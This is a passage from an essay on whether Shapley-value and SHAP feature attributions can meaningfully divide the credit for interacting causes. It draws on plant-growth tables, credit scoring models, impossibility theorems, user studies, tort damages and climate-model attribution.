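Causal knowledge helps to some extent. If people got the training because they were senior, causal Shapley values would give the training no credit, while ordinary conditional ones would still split the credit between training and seniority. But when training leads to promotion, the last two rows of the table assume the same causal effects and differ only in whether they average over the orders.

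Do-Shapley values also can't replace cc-Shapley values in the breakfast example. Neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes there. Martin and Haufe point out that a method based entirely on interventions would therefore give both features zero, even though the glucose test is useful.

None of this changes the original problem for the plants. In the evenly mixed field, neither genotype nor fertilizer affects the other, so intervening on one leaves the other's distribution unchanged. The do-Shapley values for the tallest plant are again 4.75 and 5.75.

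Lee and colleagues' counterfactual Shapley values also divide the interaction between causes by averaging, although we have better reasons for comparing the cases they use. Their method starts from the actual plant and replaces its genotype and fertilizer with draws from the population. Redrawing the genotype lowers the expected height by 6 units, redrawing the fertilizer lowers it by 7, and redrawing both lowers it by 10.5. The genotype therefore accounts for 6 units if we redraw it first and 3.5 if we redraw it second. Lee and colleagues prove that the amounts add up to the total in any order, but the individual amounts depend on the order, so they average them over the orders.

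### Points, probabilities and decisions

The argument that an interaction can disappear on a different scale also applies to models. Suppose a model predicts 10 units with neither factor, 20 with G, 30 with fertilizer and 60 with both. G adds 10 units without fertilizer and 30 with it, so the causes interact, and 20 of the 60 units appear only when both factors are present. But G doubles the output with or without fertilizer, and fertilizer triples it with or without G. On a logarithmic scale, each factor therefore adds a constant amount, and there is no joint term to divide.

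*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with simulated data in which two variables have multiplicative effects. A regression on the outcome finds a significant interaction, and a regression on its logarithm doesn't. The sign of an interaction can also change. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, discuss a study in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. If the extra risks simply added up, the combined figure would be 30.9, and if they multiplied, it would be 221.3. The observed figure is slightly above the one and far below the other. (The difference from 30.9 wasn't statistically significant.)

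We may have no good reason to prefer one scale for a biological trait, but people often use several scales for a classifier's output. Logistic regression adds up the contributions of its features to get log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an outcome happens and the probability that it doesn't. It then converts the log odds to a probability, which a lender may convert to a decision. Suppose the log odds of default are −4 for an applicant with no warning signs, and each of two warning signs adds 3. The probability of default is 2% with no warning signs, 27% with one and 88% with both. The model is additive in log odds, but a warning sign adds 25 percentage points to the probability when it appears alone and 61 when the other is also present.

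Kumar and Chandran (2021) find in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that explanations of the log odds, the probability and the decision can differ on which feature matters most, and even on whether a feature raised or lowered the output. For example, a feature at its average value has no share of the log odds but can have a positive share of the probability. This is because the probability curve flattens out, so the average probability over many people can be lower than the probability at the average log odds.

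The disagreement also appears outside simple formulas. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports that, for a model made of decision trees, the order of important features differs between log odds and probabilities. The result can also depend on when we convert between the two. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which the log odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but if we convert them to probabilities, average those, and convert back to log odds, we get 1.05.

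An increasing change of scale can't remove the interaction when reaction norms cross, as they did for Lewontin's two strains, because it can't change which strain is taller at each temperature. In a medical case from Berrington de González and Cox, having used one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight but a lower risk among obese women. Models can learn relationships like these. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated data, the effect of how long someone has had a credit record changes direction depending on how much of their available credit they use. If a model learns this relationship, expressing its output in log odds won't help us divide it.

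So in some models the lender can remove the objection to dividing an interaction by choosing a different scale. Whether this answers the objection or only hides it depends on what the lender needs to explain. Berrington de González and Cox say that an interpretable scale is more important than an additive one, and someone estimating how many defaults to expect needs probabilities.

### Does a model have a common currency?

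Sober thought we could ask how much each cause contributes only if the causes supply amounts of the same thing. Genes and environment don't supply separate amounts of height, but in some models the inputs do supply separate amounts of the output. In a traditional credit scorecard, each characteristic adds a certain number of points, and the score is their sum. We can see how many points each characteristic gave an applicant without comparing that applicant with others.

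The zero point is still a convention. We could take 20 points from everyone's payment history and add 20 to the starting score, and nobody's result would change. Such a shift changes how many points a characteristic supplies, but not the difference between two applicants. When features interact, moving the zero point of one feature also changes the apparent effects of others, as *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions* (2014) explains. If we rewrite the plant formula with h = 1 for plants without G, it becomes 12 − 2h + 14e − 10he. The fertilizer coefficient changes from 4 to 14, although the formula gives the same four heights.

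Sudjianto and Burakov measure all the evidence in a credit record in log odds, but a common unit doesn't let us trace each unit of evidence to one entry. If two entries record the same missed payment, each adds zero when we add it last, because we already know about the payment from the other. If two entries are informative only in combination, each adds the full amount when we add it last, and the sum is twice the evidence in the record.

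A neural network may seem more promising, because its last step is usually a sum. Each unit in the layer before it supplies an amount to the output, and we can read those amounts exactly. They are contributions from the network's internal units, however, and each unit usually depends on several inputs. A small network could calculate the plant's height as

10 + 2g + 4e + 10 × max(0, g + e − 1)

where max(0, …) means that the unit passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. For the tallest plant, the three terms after the 10 supply 2, 4 and 10. The 10 comes from a unit that is active only when both inputs are present, so the sum leaves us with the same interaction we started with.

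Another network could produce the same table in a different way:

10 + 4e + 2 × max(0, g − e) + 12 × max(0, g + e − 1)

Here the three terms supply 4, 0 and 12. Similarly, in Sober's height-particle example, different numbers of particles could produce the same four heights. A method such as SHAP, which uses only inputs and outputs, gives both networks the same shares, so those shares can't be counts of what the units supply. We could trace every amount in the final sum to a single feature only if each internal unit depended on one feature, and a network built that way would be an additive model.

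## What the Shapley average leaves out

SHAP gives the same shares to two networks that predict the same heights, and it can also do so for models whose predictions differ. The following comparison shows the plant table, the additive table and a new one in which G and fertilizer largely substitute for each other, so a plant that already has one gains little from the other.

| | Plant table | Additive table | Overlapping table |
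|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| G alone | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Fertilizer alone | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| Both | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Interaction | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Shapley share of G | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Shapley share of fertilizer | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Height lost if we remove G from the tallest plant | 12 | 7 | 2 |

G's share is 7 in every column because 7 is the average of 2 and 12, of 7 and 7, and of 12 and 2. If the interaction is I units, G adds 7 − I/2 to an untreated plant, and the tallest plant loses 7 + I/2 without G. The shares are compatible with any value of I, so a farmer who knows only the shares can't tell whether the tallest plant would lose 12, 7 or 2 units without G.

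With more causes, the shares leave more undetermined. For n causes there are n shares but 2ⁿ − 1 dividends, one for each non-empty set of causes. With ten features, we could choose any values for the 1,013 dividends for sets of two or more features, then adjust the ten single-feature dividends to keep every share the same.

We lose nothing in the additive table, because 7 is both what G adds and what the plant would lose without it. But we have to know already that the table is additive, and we can't learn that from the shares.

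### Equal shares in a product

Kumar and colleagues trace part of the problem to the linearity axiom. They cite the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called this axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Without it, a rule could divide the total equally among the features that have any effect. In the additive table, G and fertilizer would get 8 units each, although one adds 7 and the other adds 9. That equal split would be a poor explanation of an additive model, and Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values can be just as uninformative about a model that isn't additive.

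Their example is a model that multiplies its features together. The features are independent and each has an average of zero, so the expected output is zero unless we know all of them. The whole output appears when we add the last feature, whichever that is, so each feature gets an equal share. If three features have the values 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each gets about 6.7. But raising the first feature by one would increase the output to 40, raising the second by one would increase it to 30, and raising the third by one would increase it to 22.

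The equal shares make sense in one way, because setting any of the three features to its average would reduce the output to zero. But they don't show which change in the data would affect the prediction most.

### One number for a whole curve

A share can also mislead when there is only one feature and so no interaction. Kumar and colleagues consider the model

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

where x has a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. This person might see that an above-average x has helped and try to raise it further. But the curve peaks at 1, and raising x to 2 would lower the output to 1. The share correctly shows how far the person is above the average output, which is a different matter from which way the curve slopes.

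We can learn more about the curve by calculating the feature's share for many people and plotting it. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), this works for additive models, where the change in a feature's share exactly matches the change in the prediction. In other models, the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, may also change with age, so a doctor who sees age's share rise on the plot may wrongly conclude that the predicted risk rises by the same amount.

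The plant table has the same problem. Compared with an untreated plant, a plant with G alone has a share of 2 for G and 0 for fertilizer. Fertilizing it adds 14 units of growth and changes the shares to 7 and 9. Fertilizer's share rises by only 9, and the other 5 units go to G, although the plant's genotype hasn't changed.

### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this kind of failure extends to every method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and linearity here means that in an additive model, each feature's share depends only on that feature's own term. Integrated gradients and the interventional version of SHAP meet both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version of SHAP but don't prove one.

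Suppose someone sees only the shares and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that its output rises when a feature increases slightly, or that it falls. They may use any rule they like, including one that involves chance. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being right among all the models that fit the first hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem says that

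specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignored the shares and tossed a coin would score ½ + ½ = 1, so by this standard no rule based on the shares can do better than guessing.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the case, and that some of the baseline data lie outside the range we are asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for features with many separate values, but it doesn't apply to yes-or-no features like those in the plant table. The second is that the model could be any function in a fairly rich class. For each hypothesis, this class must include functions that behave as the hypothesis says near the case and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size can represent such functions.

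A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose half the applicants in the baseline earn $20,000 and the other half earn $80,000, and we want to explain the credit score of someone who earns $50,000. The score depends only on income. We compare two possible models, each of which connects the points shown with straight lines.

| Income | $20,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
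| Rising model | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Falling model | 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

In both models the baseline average is 40 and the applicant scores 50, so income gets a share of +10. An extra $1,000 of income would raise the score by 1 point in the rising model and lower it by 1 point in the falling model, so no rule that uses only the share can predict this change correctly in both models.

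The general proof keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes the function further away until the baseline average produces whatever share we want. So a feature can also get different shares in models that behave identically near the case. If the rising model gave people who earn $80,000 a score of 80 instead of 60, income's share would fall from +10 to 0, although scores would stay the same for everyone who earns between $40,000 and $60,000.

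The theorem doesn't depend on interaction, because the functions in its proof are additive. It generalizes the problem with the curve that peaks at 1, whereas the three plant tables show a separate loss.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that every rule fails on some model. A lender might reasonably reply that the rule it uses does not fail on its own model. Bilodeau and colleagues give two answers to this objection.

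One result is about averages over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the share at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For example, suppose n is 2 and x has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.6. The slope of the model at x = 1 is 2a − 1, and the share is 0.4a − 1. The signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

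They also answer with experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and tested whether attributions could show which direction to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as taking its gradient (its slope in each feature), sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, no method was much better than guessing.

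For the question about direction, the experiments treated a large positive share as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Lundberg and Lee never defined SHAP values that way, so a defender can fairly say that the experiments tested something the method was not defined to measure. But people often use SHAP values this way. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on overall survival.

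The theorem leaves open several ways of learning about a model. If the model is linear, the attributions are enough to work out its behaviour. The gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. We can also change the inputs and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether small changes to ten features affect the output. The check would give no false alarms and have at least a 90% chance of detecting a real effect.

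In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what else we need to know about a model to learn something from its explanations. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the explained prediction alone would allow. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a known depth limit. A case's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can make any predictions on a finite set of other cases without changing that average or those outputs.

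The negative result holds even for additive models built from such trees, and even if we see explanations for many cases. It is compatible with the claim that plotting shares recovers the curve of an additive model, because if the curve can jump anywhere, we can't infer anything for certain about the values between a hundred known points. Günther and colleagues set a strict standard by requiring an explanation to rule something out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models very improbable, which is closer to how a data scientist would use explanations.

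They conclude that SHAP is still a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging, but that people who need reliable conclusions should also get information about how complex or stable the model is. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) goes further by dropping completeness, which it calls "overly restrictive," and keeping only linearity. It then builds attributions from simple functions that we can explain with confidence. This removes one of the theorem's conditions, but the shares no longer have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

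### How people read SHAP charts

These losses would matter less if users knew about them. In an early study from 2020, Kaur and colleagues examined how data scientists used interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. According to Kumar and colleagues' summary, many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

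More recent research has measured the problem in people without such training. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They showed each person a chart with a SHAP value for every feature. All nine could use it to say which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. Four also thought it showed what would happen if a feature changed. One reasoned that the features with negative values must be too low, so the applicant should increase them.

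Xuan and colleagues then ran an online study with 316 participants, 54 of whom saw only SHAP charts with the applicants' details and a short note. These 54 answered ten questions about two new applicants and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation". On the four questions they could answer from the charts, they were right 67.6% of the time. The other six, such as what would happen if a feature increased or what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50, couldn't be answered from the charts. Participants recognized this only 28.7% of the time.

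Other participants had first practised with a chatbot. When it explained what the charts couldn't show, recognition of unanswerable questions rose to 49.7%, and when it also supplied a different explanation that did answer the question, recognition rose to 65.7%. These participants also did better on the questions that the charts could answer, so they hadn't simply learned to say "cannot tell" more often. But even the best group missed about a third of the unanswerable questions. In the interviews, putting several kinds of explanation on one screen didn't reliably correct people's mistakes, and some people took the additional charts as confirmation of what they already believed.

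Professional users may not do much better. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. They saw the model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values. No version reliably improved their accuracy, but three raised the odds of greater confidence by about 50%. The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Still, higher confidence without a clear gain in accuracy is worrying in fraud detection.

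*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six kinds of visualization, including two SHAP charts, with biased models, and found that comprehension and trust were inversely related. That may be a good sign, since people who understand a biased model should trust it less. It also means that trust in a chart isn't evidence that people have understood it.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One said SHAP charts made the model understandable, while two others thought they could be misleading. The experts considered the charts only partly suitable for contesting a decision, though one said customers would at least know where to ask further questions.

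### Showing the interactions as well

Bilodeau and colleagues object that for any behaviour we might want to test, we can find models that differ in exactly that behaviour and still get the same attribution. They accept that two different models can always have the same summary, so a defender doesn't answer them by replying that every summary loses information. Similarly, an average income is useful for estimating a country's total income but a poor guide to how many people are poor.

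We can also restore some of what the shares leave out by reporting interactions beside them. For two yes-or-no causes, one more number is enough. If the farmer knows that the shares are 7 and 9 and that the interaction I is −10, he can calculate that the tallest plant would lose 7 + I/2 = 2 units without G, and he can work out the whole overlapping table from the starting height of 10. With many features the list of interactions becomes long, but the user could see from even a few large ones that a share should not be treated as the effect of a change.

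The warning has to be understandable, though. *FINCH* (2025) tested a tool that shows how features interact in a single prediction. All the participants were highly experienced in machine learning, and all struggled with the display of interaction effects, although three eventually felt they understood it. Interaction values also wouldn't help with the curve that peaks at 1, because it has only one feature. For that curve, we need to see how the output changes as the feature varies.

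### When the loss matters

The loss matters most to someone who wants to change the outcome. Suppose the three plant tables again show credit scores, with a steady job in place of G and a long credit history in place of fertilizer. An applicant with neither scores 10, below the passing score of 18. The lender explains the refusal by comparing the applicant with someone who has both and scores 26. In all three tables, the missing job gets a share of −7 and the short credit history gets −9.

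| | Score with a job alone | Score with a long history alone | What the applicant needs to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant table | 12 | 14 | Both |
| Additive table | 17 | 19 | A long history |
| Overlapping table | 22 | 24 | Either one |

Suppose an applicant could find a job this month but would need years to build up a credit history. In the last case, the applicant should find a job at once. In the other two, a job alone wouldn't be enough. The Shapley explanation is the same in all three cases. Choosing a successful applicant as the baseline doesn't solve this because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the effect of changing one feature to match that person is only one of the numbers in the average. The lender could give better advice by running the model with each change the applicant might realistically make.

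The loss is less serious when we use shares to decide what to examine next. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), practitioners often average the absolute size of each feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with small averages. Averaging over many cases can keep them from discarding a feature just because its effects cancel out in one case. Suppose G adds 5 units to an unfertilized plant but takes 5 away from a fertilized one. Compared with an untreated plant, G's share is 0 for a plant with both G and fertilizer, but 5 for a plant with G alone, so the average over a field with both kinds of plant isn't zero. Before discarding features with low averages, a researcher can test the model with and without them. A high average for a feature that shouldn't matter, such as a patient's record number, is also worth checking, even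 if the exact share means little.

Someone who only needs to account for a total may not need what the average leaves out. The Shapley shares are enough for a report on why the overall success rate fell at Zhou and colleagues' two data centres. But if the managers want to know how much they would gain by reversing the shift in traffic, they need a different figure, 13.3 percentage points. The shift's share, a loss of 12.4 points, is close to that only because the interaction happens to be small.

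## Whether a share of an interaction is a fact or a convention

Crediting 7 units to G and 9 to fertilizer is enough if the shares only need to add up to the 16 units the plant gained. But 5 of G's 7 units are half of the 10 that appear only when both factors are present. The shares would still add up to 16 if we gave G 3.3 of those 10, as the proportional rule does, or all 10. If the equal split is correct and not just convenient, some fact about the plant should make it correct.

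One possibility is that G really supplied 5 of the interaction's 10 units. We could check this in Sober's imaginary plants, which grow by receiving height particles. In the version where G supplies 9 units to the tallest plant and fertilizer supplies 7, G's part of the interaction is 7 units and fertilizer's is 3. The Shapley shares are still 7 for G and 9 for fertilizer, because they depend only on the four heights. They therefore wrongly rank fertilizer above G, and would be right only if G supplied 7 units.

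The 5 units of interaction credited to G are an average over the two orders in which the factors could be added. Adding G to a fertilized plant brings in all 10 units, and adding it to an unfertilized plant brings in none. The average would be a fact if the farmer tossed a coin to decide which factor to add first, because we should then expect G to add 7 units, including 5 from the interaction. But the seed had its genotype before anyone applied fertilizer, so there was no random order for the average to describe.

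### Equal treatment of equals

The equal split comes from the symmetry axiom, because the two factors are interchangeable in producing those 10 units. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes symmetry as "equal treatment of equals". This is a strong reason for an equal split when people are dividing money. Suppose two business partners earn $10,000 that neither could have earned alone. Each has a claim on the money, and a partner who wants more than half has to justify it to the other. If neither can, each should get half.

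Crediting fertilizer with only 3 of the 10 units isn't unfair, because neither genes nor fertilizer can have a claim to a share. Having no reason to choose a split of 7 and 3 also isn't evidence for 5 and 5. If two people claim the same wallet and neither can prove ownership, a judge might order them to share the cash equally, but the order wouldn't show that half the notes had belonged to each.

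We can defend symmetry without appealing to fairness. Suppose G's share depends only on the gains in the table. The interaction alone is a game with gains of 0 for G, 0 for fertilizer and 10 for both. Swapping the labels "G" and "fertilizer" leaves these numbers unchanged. A rule that gave G 7 units before the swap would have to give 7 to the other factor after it, though nothing about the plant had changed. Only an equal split avoids this. The argument holds if each factor has a share and the heights determine it. Lewontin denies the first assumption, and the height particles show how the second could be false.

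Whether two causes count as equals also depends on what we compare the outcome with. Suppose a player wins a prize by rolling a six and tossing heads. If we compare the win with a case where neither happens, the roll and the toss are interchangeable and get half the credit each. If we compare it with the average player's 1 in 12 chance of winning, the roll gets 68% of the credit and the toss 32%, because a six alone raises the chance to 1/2, while heads alone raises it only to 1/6.

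People judge this case the same way. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, in *Degrees of Token Causality* (2026), report that people give the six a higher causal rating than the heads. But when either of two events would have been enough and both happen, people give the more probable one the higher rating. The Shapley value gives equal shares in that case, whether we compare the winner with someone who got neither result or with the average player. So we can't defend the equal split as matching how people ordinarily assign credit.

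### Rules that divide it differently

Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2020), drop the symmetry axiom and keep efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom. They can then give some orders more weight than others. If p is the weight on the order in which G comes first, then

share of G = 2p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 10p

The amount credited to G rises from 2 to 12 units as p goes from 1 to 0, so the three remaining axioms allow us to give G anywhere from none to all of the interaction.

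They drop symmetry because it splits credit equally between a cause and its effect when the two carry the same information. Instead, they admit only orders that put known causes first, as in the rule that always put training before seniority.

The choice can change an explanation greatly. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When they put age, sex, race and native country before features such as marital status and occupation, sex had the largest share. They take this to mean that sex predicts much of the variation in the later features, and so predicts income well by itself.

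For a different question, Frye and colleagues put some effects before their causes. Suppose a college is allowed to consider which department an applicant chose, even though men and women tend to choose different departments. Their test for unfair discrimination would put department before gender, so that gender's share includes only the influence that department doesn't account for. The same causal diagram can therefore justify opposite orders, depending on what we want to know. For the plants, neither factor affects the other, so causal knowledge doesn't exclude either order, and the method goes back to weighting the orders equally. That is a sensible default, but nothing we have learned about the plant favours it.

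In 2009, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed another rule, which Kaiserman (2016) discusses in *Cause and Context*. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, they count how many sets of causes produce it with the help of a particular cause. That cause's share is its count divided by the total for all the causes. Kaiserman says the shares match either the normalised Banzhaf index or the Public Good Index, both measures of voting power, depending on which sets we count.

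To see how these differ from the Shapley value, suppose a plant grows 10 extra units if it has G and fertilizer, a lamp, or both, and gains nothing otherwise. Our plant has all three factors. Three sets of causes are sufficient for the extra growth: G with fertilizer, G with the lamp, and all three together.

The Banzhaf index counts the sufficient sets that would stop being sufficient without a given cause. G is essential to all three sets, while fertilizer and the lamp are each essential to one, so the ratio is 3 to 1 to 1. The Public Good Index counts only sets with no unnecessary members, which leaves the two pairs and a ratio of 2 to 1 to 1. The Shapley value counts the orders in which a cause completes a sufficient set. G does so in four of the six orders, and the other causes in one each.

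| Rule | G | Fertilizer | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 6.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Public Good Index | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Each of the three rows adds up to 10, apart from rounding, and treats fertilizer and the lamp alike. If the shares described how much of the growth each cause produced, at most one row could be right, but we could not tell which, even after measuring the plant under every combination of factors.

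Of the three rules, only the Shapley value satisfies linearity, which an advocate could cite in its favor. Braham and van Hees considered this axiom hard to justify for single events. Combining two games creates a new structure of causes, and they saw no reason why the shares in it should follow from the shares in the original games. Linearity still helps when adding up credit across many plants, but that supports it only as an accounting convention. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, follow Braham and van Hees in treating harms with more than enough causes as games, but they use the Shapley value to divide them.

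When an effect has only two causes and both are necessary, all three rules give half the effect to each. Each rule already gives interchangeable causes equal shares, so their agreement isn't independent support for the equal split.

### Dividing damages

In tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, a court may have to divide a loss even when inspecting the loss cannot show how to divide it. Suppose a careless driver injures a pedestrian, causing $60,000 of harm, and a careless surgeon then makes the injury worse, causing another $40,000. Without the driver there would have been no operation, so the additional $40,000 of harm would not have happened without both of them.

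Ferey and Dehez argue that charging the driver $60,000 and the surgeon $40,000 isn't necessarily fair, because the driver also helped to bring about the later $40,000 of harm. The Shapley value splits that $40,000 equally, so the driver pays $80,000 and the surgeon $20,000. If a third person then made the injury worse again, all three would share the new harm equally.

They don't think a court has to accept these amounts. They call a division unobjectionable if each wrongdoer pays at least the harm they would have caused alone and at most the harm their absence would have prevented. (With more than two wrongdoers, the same limits apply to every group of them.) The driver could therefore pay anything from $60,000 to $100,000, and the surgeon would pay the rest. A judge who thinks the surgeon behaved much worse might assign the surgeon three quarters of the later harm, or $30,000, and the driver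 the remaining $70,000.

Ferey and Dehez show that, when injuries follow one another like this, every unobjectionable division corresponds to some choice of weights. They compare the method with the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Equal weights give what they call a fair compromise, but a court can use unequal weights to take misconduct into account.

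If we apply their test to the plant table, G must get at least the 2 units it adds alone and at most the 12 units the plant would lose without it. Every division of the interaction falls within these limits. In court, a judge can use the wrongdoers' conduct to choose among the permitted divisions. Genotypes and fertilizers can't be at fault, so we have no similar basis for choosing a division for the plant.

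The court also has a reason to divide the whole amount, since someone has to pay the $40,000. When a court with the authority to decide rules that the surgeon owes $20,000, the ruling makes that true. The ruling can't make it true that the surgeon caused exactly half of the later injury, but the court can divide the payment without that being true.

We can also choose a rule for its effect on behaviour. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (2021) finds that the Shapley value gives injurers optimal incentives when they act simultaneously. A test that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions does so too, although the paper gives reasons to consider the Shapley value more satisfactory. Such arguments help us choose between conventions, but they don't establish how much of a past injury each person caused.

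### Dividing a rise in temperature

Climate modellers who divide warming among its causes don't have to send anyone a bill. In 1993, Stein and Alpert separated a model's response into the effects of single factors and the interactions among them. In 2021, Lunt and colleagues proposed ways to turn such a list into one number for each factor. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, a paper from September 2026, calls the first task decomposition and the second attribution. It reports four properties that Lunt and colleagues wanted an attribution to have:

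- Completeness: the contributions add up to the total change.
- Purity: there is no separate leftover term.
- Uniqueness: the result doesn't depend on an arbitrarily chosen order.
- Symmetry: swapping the starting point and the end point reverses the sign of every contribution.

This last property shares its name with a Shapley axiom, but that axiom concerns swapping two factors. Two of Lunt and colleagues' methods have all four properties. One averages over the orders in which the factors can change, and the other divides each interaction equally among its factors. Lunt and colleagues had shown that the two methods agree for up to four factors and conjectured that they always do. The 2026 paper proves this by showing that both are formulas for the Shapley value.

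We can also argue for the equal split without appealing to fairness, by reversing the comparison. Suppose we start from the tallest plant and remove the factors, again putting weight p on the order in which G comes first. The plant loses 12 units if we remove G first and 2 if we remove it second, so the average loss is 2 + 10p. When we added the factors, G's average gain was 12 − 10p. The two are equal only if p is ½. So if we average over orders with fixed weights and want the same breakdown whether we add or remove the factors, we have to weight the two orders equally.

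But the Shapley value isn't the only division that satisfies the four properties, as the 2026 paper points out. Giving G and fertilizer 8 units each also satisfies them, though it describes the plant poorly, because fertilizer makes more difference than G whether we add the factors or remove them. We need a further requirement to exclude this division. An account that works in both directions is convenient, but we can correctly say that G added 2 units first and fertilizer then added 14 without claiming that removing the factors in the same order would produce the same amounts.

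In its main example, the paper applies the Shapley value to a simplified climate model with 14 factors. The outcome is warming above 2°C, summed over the years to 2100 in a high-emissions scenario and measured in degree-years (one degree above the limit for one year). Together the factors produce 141.3 degree-years, but their separate effects add up to only 108.9. The other 32.5, or 23%, come from factors acting together. The Shapley value assigns 126.8 degree-years to carbon dioxide and 17.5 to methane, and some other factors have negative shares because they cool the planet.

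A threshold can produce interactions even if the temperature changes are additive. Suppose the limit is 2°C, and one factor warms the planet by 1.9°C and another by 0.3°C for the same ten years. Neither factor exceeds the limit alone. Together they exceed it by 0.2°C for ten years, or 2 degree-years, and the Shapley value assigns 1 degree-year to each.

In this example the factors do share a unit, since each supplies some degrees of warming. The first supplies 86% of the warming but is assigned only half of the overshoot. One can defend this equal split because the overshoot needed both factors. Dividing the overshoot in proportion to the warming is also reasonable, and has a better claim to measure what each factor supplied. Neither division shows that removing either factor would eliminate the overshoot.

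### Does causation come in degrees?

Philosophers disagree about whether one event can be more of a cause than another. If causation never comes in degrees, there may be no fact about how much of an interaction belongs to each cause. Even if it does, we still need a reason to think that half the interaction is the right share.

Kaiserman thinks causation is all or nothing, but that causes can contribute to it in different degrees. He compares it to Alice and Bob joining hands around a tree. Neither surrounds the tree alone, and it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it because she has longer arms. In the same way, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm can cause a crash together, with one contributing more than the other.

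He distinguishes contributing to causing an effect from causing part of it, as when one person causes part of a lake's pollution. On this view, G and fertilizer together caused all 10 units of the interaction, and it would be a mistake to take a Shapley share to mean that each caused 5. The remaining question is how much each contributed to causing the 10.

Kaiserman answers such questions by comparing how close each cause came to being enough. For two causes, his formula is

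contribution of G = P(effect given G) / [P(effect given G) + P(effect given fertilizer)]

To avoid misleading correlations, he calculates these probabilities as if someone had intervened to supply the cause. In the evenly mixed field, a plant that we give G has a 50% chance of getting the extra 10 units, and so does a plant that we fertilize, so each cause contributes half. If the farmer fertilizes 90% of the plants, the probability rises to 90% for a plant given G and stays at 50% for a fertilized plant. The contributions become 64% for G and 36% for fertilizer. The correct split for the same plant therefore depends on the field it grows in.

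Kaiserman accepts that these degrees depend on what we hold fixed in a given context, so they aren't the intrinsic amount that Sober was looking for. He also criticizes Braham and van Hees's rule because it always gives equal shares when two causes are both necessary, whereas he thinks the drunkenness might still have contributed more than the rain. The same criticism applies to splitting the plant's interaction equally, if the split is meant to measure his kind of contribution.

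In *Causation comes in degrees*, Demirtas (2022) defends the everyday idea that one cause can be more important than another, without endorsing a particular way to measure importance. He considers the objection that no cause can be more important than another if all of them are necessary and none is sufficient. He replies with an example in which we need ten gallons of water in a tank. Suzy has seven gallons, Timmy has three, and nobody else has any. Both contributions are necessary, but it seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more.

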